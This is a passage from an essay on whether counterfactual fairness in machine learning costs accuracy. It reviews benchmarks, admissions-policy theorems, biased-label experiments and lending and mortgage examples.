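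MirrorFair passed in 93 per cent of cases and CFSA in 85 per cent, but these rates come from different tests. MAAT, a competing method that averages a fair model with an accurate one, passed in 88 per cent of cases in Xiao and colleagues' experiments and in 77 per cent in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

The same standard can be applied to counterfactual fairness. If a random share of people get the same constant prediction in the actual and counterfactual cases, the Wasserstein distance shrinks by that share. On Adult, the unaware model in the EXOC paper is 80.0 per cent accurate and has a distance of 2.43. Overwriting 35 per cent of its predictions in this way would cut the distance to 1.58, the same as EXOC's, and leave accuracy at about 77.3 per cent. EXOC is 74.8 per cent accurate, and Fair K and CLAIRE do worse. On the paper's other fairness measure, EXOC and random flipping are within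 about a point of each other.

On the law school data, all three methods easily beat random flipping. Making the unaware model as fair as EXOC by random flipping would raise its error to about 0.93, compared with EXOC's 0.902. The large losses on Adult therefore seem to result at least as much from weak methods as from any loss of accuracy that fairness makes unavoidable.

### The choices a benchmark has to make

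Defrance and colleagues argue that asking which method is best on a given dataset is of little practical use, because methods solve different problems. Their benchmark, ABCFair, makes the user settle four questions before comparing anything:

- Does the method change the training data, the training process or the finished predictions?
- Does the user want to protect two groups, several attributes separately or every combination of attributes?
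- Which definition of fairness applies?
- Does the model give yes-or-no decisions or scores?

They ran ten methods and reported the best performance each could reach while keeping unfairness below a fixed limit. A lender with a legal limit to meet could use such a figure directly, unlike an area under a curve.

The rankings of methods depended on whether they were judged on scores or on yes-or-no decisions. In a task on public health insurance, Defrance and colleagues measured an AUROC of 81.2 per cent for the ordinary model but only 68 to 70 per cent for Error Parity, which sets a different cut-off for each group. Error Parity was designed for yes-or-no decisions, and on those its accuracy was within about half a point of the ordinary model's 78.8 per cent. The choice of groups also affected how unfair a model appeared. The same ordinary model violated demographic parity by 0.046 with two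 groups, by 0.17 with several attributes taken separately and by 0.48 with every combination of them.

It was hard to reach very low levels of unfairness by changing only the training data. Methods that change the training process often improved several kinds of fairness at once, including some they were not designed to improve.

ABCFair covers group criteria and leaves causal ones to future work, so it can't rank the methods in the table above. A causal version would need a fifth question, about which model generates the test counterfactuals. It could score every method on counterfactuals from several generators, to reduce the advantage of any one generator, and include semi-synthetic data, where the true counterfactuals are known.

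Defrance and colleagues also used a dataset built from the same Portuguese school records that Kim and Kim studied. It contains volunteers' guesses about which of 856 students would succeed, along with the students' real results. The models were trained on the guesses, which the researchers assume to be the more biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses but more accurate when judged against the real results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worst on the real results. The dataset is small and the fairness measures are gaps between groups, but every loss in the table above was measured against the same kind of labels the model was trained on.

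## Whether the lost accuracy is a real loss

Most published accuracy losses measure how much worse a fair model predicts recorded outcomes. These losses matter if worse predictions lead to worse decisions and the records measure what the decision-maker wants to know. Some critics argue that counterfactual fairness leads to bad decisions even for the groups its advocates want to protect. Some defenders reply that the records are biased, so a model that fits them less well may be closer to the truth.

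### A theorem about admissions

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, study decisions instead of predictions. In their example, a college can admit half of its applicants and wants both graduates and diversity. The value of admitting an applicant with record x is

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ · 1(target group),

where the last factor is 1 for members of an under-represented group and 0 for everyone else. People who care more about diversity choose a larger λ. One policy strongly Pareto dominates another if it needs no extra places and everybody prefers it, whatever their λ.

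Their main theorem covers several causal criteria, including path-specific fairness. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of these criteria has an alternative that strongly dominates it. For path-specific fairness, the theorem assumes that:

- everybody ranks the applicants within each group in the same order, and agrees on which ones are worth admitting at all;
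- each group has some applicants worth admitting;
- the value of applicants varies smoothly, with no cluster at a single value;
- the fairness condition compares people by a coarse summary of their records, and at least two values of that summary occur in every group.

"Almost every" means that a distribution picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. The proof compares the number of conditions with the number of choices. Only policies with one cut-off per group can be undominated, so a college with two groups has two cut-offs to choose. The limit on places imposes one condition and path-specific fairness adds at least two more, and two cut-offs usually can't satisfy them all. Demographic parity adds only one condition, so an undominated policy can satisfy it.

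In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the result to anyone who wants both a better-prepared class and more students from the target group, however they combine the two goals. They also acknowledge that the theorem does not apply if the fairness condition uses the whole record, including the protected attribute. The original definition of counterfactual fairness does use the whole record, so the case against it depends on a second theorem.

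### When exact fairness requires a lottery

The second theorem concerns applicants whose records don't show what they would have scored in the other group. Suppose any score is possible in that group, and take an applicant whose record has the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance over all the records that applicant might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every one of those records has the maximum chance, so everyone in the other group must have it. The same condition then gives that chance to everyone in the first group too, so the college has to hold a lottery.

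Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 imaginary applicants, a third of them from the target group. Each noise term below has a standard normal distribution:

- opportunity = 1 + noise, or 0 + noise in the target group
- preparation = opportunity + noise
- score = 50 + 4 · opportunity + 4 · preparation + opportunity · preparation + 7 · noise

The college sees only race and the score. Under a lottery, about 16,700 of its 50,000 places go to the target group. By these equations, half of those students and 67.5 per cent of the others would graduate, for a total of about 30,800 graduates. Admitting the best-scoring half of each group would produce more graduates with the same racial mix. The college could then give the target group a few more places and still do better than the lottery on both goals.

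The lottery depends on the product term in the last equation. Without that term, moving any student out of the target group would add exactly 8 points to their score. The college could then set its cut-offs 8 points apart and admit the best-scoring half of each group. That policy is counterfactually fair, and no alternative does better on both goals.

Nilforoshan and colleagues mention this exception but expect constant effects to be rare, because race probably affects scores in complicated ways. That is plausible, but small departures from a constant effect need not matter much. With the product term, a student from the target group would gain 9 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so cut-offs 9 points apart would leave most decisions unchanged. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say that the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate constraints, but only exact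 constraints lead to the lottery.

The admissions model with coaching is another exception, because its effect is also constant. Suppose the school ranks its applicants with each of the three predictors and admits the top half.

| Ranking by | Average grade of admitted students | Places for group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best predictor, 2X − A | 2.15 | 40% |
| Line from X alone, 1.8X − 0.4 | 2.10 | 31% |
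| Fair predictor, 2(X − A) + 0.5 | 2.10 | 50% |

No policy does better than the fair one on both the grades of admitted students and the number admitted from the uncoached group. A school would choose the fair policy if it valued admitting a student from that group as much as one extra grade point. The policy that leaves out group membership does worse than the best predictor on both measures.

The average grade falls by only about 2 per cent under the fair policy because the students who gain or lose a place are close to the cut-off. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied how agencies allocate limited resources in several policy areas. They found negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, whatever the amount of resources or the relative size of the protected groups, possibly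 for a similar reason. But their fairness criterion compares groups, so the result does not show that counterfactual fairness would reduce accuracy as little.

### Which goals count

The theorem covers only the goals in its formula. For someone who also values counterfactual fairness for its own sake, the alternative policy is worse in one respect. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that one might prefer a fair process on principle, or because it creates trust, but they object that supporters of formal criteria often do not explain the ethical basis for those criteria. This objection is weaker against counterfactual fairness because Loftus and colleagues defended it on luck-egalitarian grounds.

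Silva adds that counterfactual fairness constrains a predictor and leaves the choice of loss function open. For decisions that change people's lives, he and his co-authors go beyond the usual definition. The 2023 paper *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* proposes a criterion based on how decisions affect people. In the same college example, a range of undominated policies satisfies it.

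The goal itself can also be unfair. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) examines this possibility and gives an example in which every policy that meets the constraint implied by counterfactual fairness seems unfair. Correcting the goal is therefore a separate task from constraining the model.

The people being judged sometimes benefit from accuracy. Few patients, for example, would want a less accurate diagnosis for the sake of equal treatment. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a diabetes score based on age and body mass index. Among patients with a predicted risk of 1.5 per cent, about 1 per cent of white patients and 3 per cent of Asian patients have the disease. A clinic that screened everyone above that score would test too many white patients and too few Asian ones. A counterfactually fair score would have a similar fault if race affects the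 risk, because it would have to leave that effect out.

### If the records are wrong

The diabetes example assumes the outcome is accurate. Suppose instead that teachers in the admissions model mark group 1 too generously, so true merit is 2U + noise but the records add one point for members of group 1. The table compares the predictors against both the records and true merit. The merit column ignores any constant that a predictor adds for everybody, since this would not affect who gets a place.

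| Predictor | Excess error on recorded grades | Excess error on merit |
|---|---|---|
| Best predictor, 2X − A | 0 | 0.25 |
| Line from X alone, 1.8X − 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Fair predictor, 2(X − A) + 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The fair predictor moves from last place to first. Its loss of 0.25, the lowest possible under exact fairness, arose only because it did not reproduce the marking error.

In practice, a gap in grades may be partly marking error and partly a real difference in merit. If a share s of the extra point is marking error, the excess error in predicting merit is (1 − s)²/4 for the fair predictor and s²/4 for the best predictor of recorded grades. The fair predictor therefore predicts merit more accurately if more than half of the gap is marking error.

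### Tests against corrected outcomes

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea by adding bias to data. They generated some datasets from scratch and based others on COMPAS, where they treated the recorded reoffending as true and then corrupted it according to the protected attribute. They also removed records so that both groups had the same true rate of reoffending. The fair classifiers aimed for demographic parity.

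Fair classifiers were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary one when judged by the corrupted outcomes, but they were more accurate when judged by the true outcomes, and their lead grew with the amount of bias. When Wick and colleagues kept the real difference between the groups in COMPAS, fairness reduced accuracy until there was enough bias in the labels, and then improved it, as the formula with s predicts. They say that their conclusions do not apply where their assumptions fail.

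The remedy also has to match the kind of bias. *Unlocking Fairness* distinguishes biased labels from selection bias, in which the training data are an unrepresentative sample of people. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined the experiment and found that reweighing, which changes how much each training example counts, corrects selection bias but not biased labels.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, give a theoretical argument based on equal opportunity. In their example, exam scores have a standard deviation of 1 and these averages:

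| Group | Unqualified | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged | 1 | 4 |
| Advantaged | 0 | 4 |

If half of each group is qualified, the most accurate cut-offs are 2.5 for the disadvantaged group and 2 for the other. These reject 6.7 per cent of qualified people in the disadvantaged group and 2.3 per cent in the other. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2 makes the two rates equal, but raises that group's overall error from 6.7 to 9.1 per cent.

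In hypothetical ideal data where unqualified members of the disadvantaged group also average 0, a cut-off of 2 is both fair and as accurate as possible. Dutta and colleagues prove that such ideal distributions always exist when the scores separate qualified from unqualified people less well in one group, so their existence is not evidence that the real records are biased. They are also not unique, so somebody has to choose one.

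Dutta and colleagues also propose reducing the trade-off, without changing the outcomes, by collecting more information about the disadvantaged group. They prove that a new feature helps if and only if it improves prediction of the outcome beyond what the existing features allow. An interview might do this for job applicants with uninformative CVs.

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, define the ideal world in explicitly causal terms, as a "fictitious and normatively desired" world where the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome. Equalized odds and predictive parity don't conflict in that world, as Kusner and colleagues had argued for their own target.

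Two methods, fairadapt and warping, approximate this world by changing the data before training. Both match ranks between groups for the features and the outcome, and both need a correct causal graph.

Leininger and colleagues first simulated credit applications 25 times and trained models on the unaltered data with a parity penalty. As they strengthened the penalty, accuracy fell on unaltered test data but rose on data from the simulated ideal world and on test data adjusted with either method.

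They then repeated the exercise on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9 per cent of white applicants and 48.6 per cent of Black applicants. The table gives results for models trained and tested on the same version of the data, without a penalty. A parity score of 1 means equal rates of positive predictions.

| Version of the data | Parity, simulation | AUROC, simulation | Parity, mortgages | AUROC, mortgages |
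|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.825 | 0.887 | 0.809 | 0.716 |
| True ideal world | 0.987 | 0.897 | – | – |
| fairadapt | 0.982 | 0.886 | 0.989 | 0.712 |
| Warping | 0.982 | 0.893 | 0.994 | 0.713 |

Leininger and colleagues conclude that practitioners no longer have to choose between fairness and accuracy. The simulation supports this where the ideal world is the right standard. The mortgage result is much weaker evidence, because each row uses different test outcomes. After a method has removed the racial gap from those outcomes, a model whose predictions have no gap will fit them well. The result would look the same whether the original gap came from prejudiced lenders or from real differences in applicants' ability to repay. The data record approvals but not repayments, so nobody can use them to tell which explanation is right.

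An independent measure of the outcome avoids this circularity. The small school dataset from Defrance and colleagues includes students' real results, which fairer models predicted better, so it is stronger evidence than any simulation.

### Biased records and unjust outcomes

These tests do not help a lender whose records are accurate. Unequal policing can distort arrest records, but a record of a missed loan payment is usually accurate, even if an employer's prejudice caused the borrower to miss it.

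Suppose that equally qualified borrowers from two groups of the same size default at rates of 10 and 20 per cent, and that prejudice at work explains the whole difference. A lender earns $150 on each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each default. On average, it makes $35 on a loan to the first group and loses $80 on a loan to the second.

The counterfactually fair prediction is 15 per cent for everybody. If the lender approves both groups, it loses an average of $22.50 per loan, and if it rejects both, it gives up the profitable loans. The injustice may be a good reason for the lender, the employers or the public to bear that loss, but the loss remains. Borrowers who default may also be worse off for having taken the loan.

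If the figures of 10 and 20 per cent were instead arrest rates, and both groups actually offended at 10 per cent, a court would lose nothing by ignoring the difference. Kusner and colleagues' moral argument applies to both cases, since group membership influences the record in each. But only the case where the groups offend at the same rate supports the claim that there is no trade-off.

Many recorded outcomes combine real differences with differences in how they are measured. First-year grades may reflect both generous marking and real differences in teaching. Loan default is also not fully objective if a bank gives some customers more time to pay than others.

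### Data that could tell the two apart

In the admissions model, the school cannot tell from more records of the same kind whether coaching teaches students something or teachers mark the coached group too generously, because the scores and grades are identical in both cases. It needs a second measure of the outcome that does not share the suspected bias. For example, it could have other teachers re-mark the exam papers with the names removed. If the gap between equally prepared students disappears, the marking was biased. If the gap remains, the difference in performance is probably real.

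For crime, researchers could compare arrests with surveys that ask people about offences they have committed or suffered. In an earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) recommend predicting arrests for violent offences instead of minor ones, because researchers believe unequal policing distorts those arrests less. A hospital could likewise check patients' past medical costs against direct measurements of their health.

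A lender also has no repayment records for the people it rejected. It could approve a small random sample of them and see how many repay. If those from one group repay more often than those from the other with the same predicted risk, the lender's model overstates the first group's risk. If they repay equally often, the predictions are sound in that respect, and the remaining question is who should bear the consequences of the injustice they reflect.
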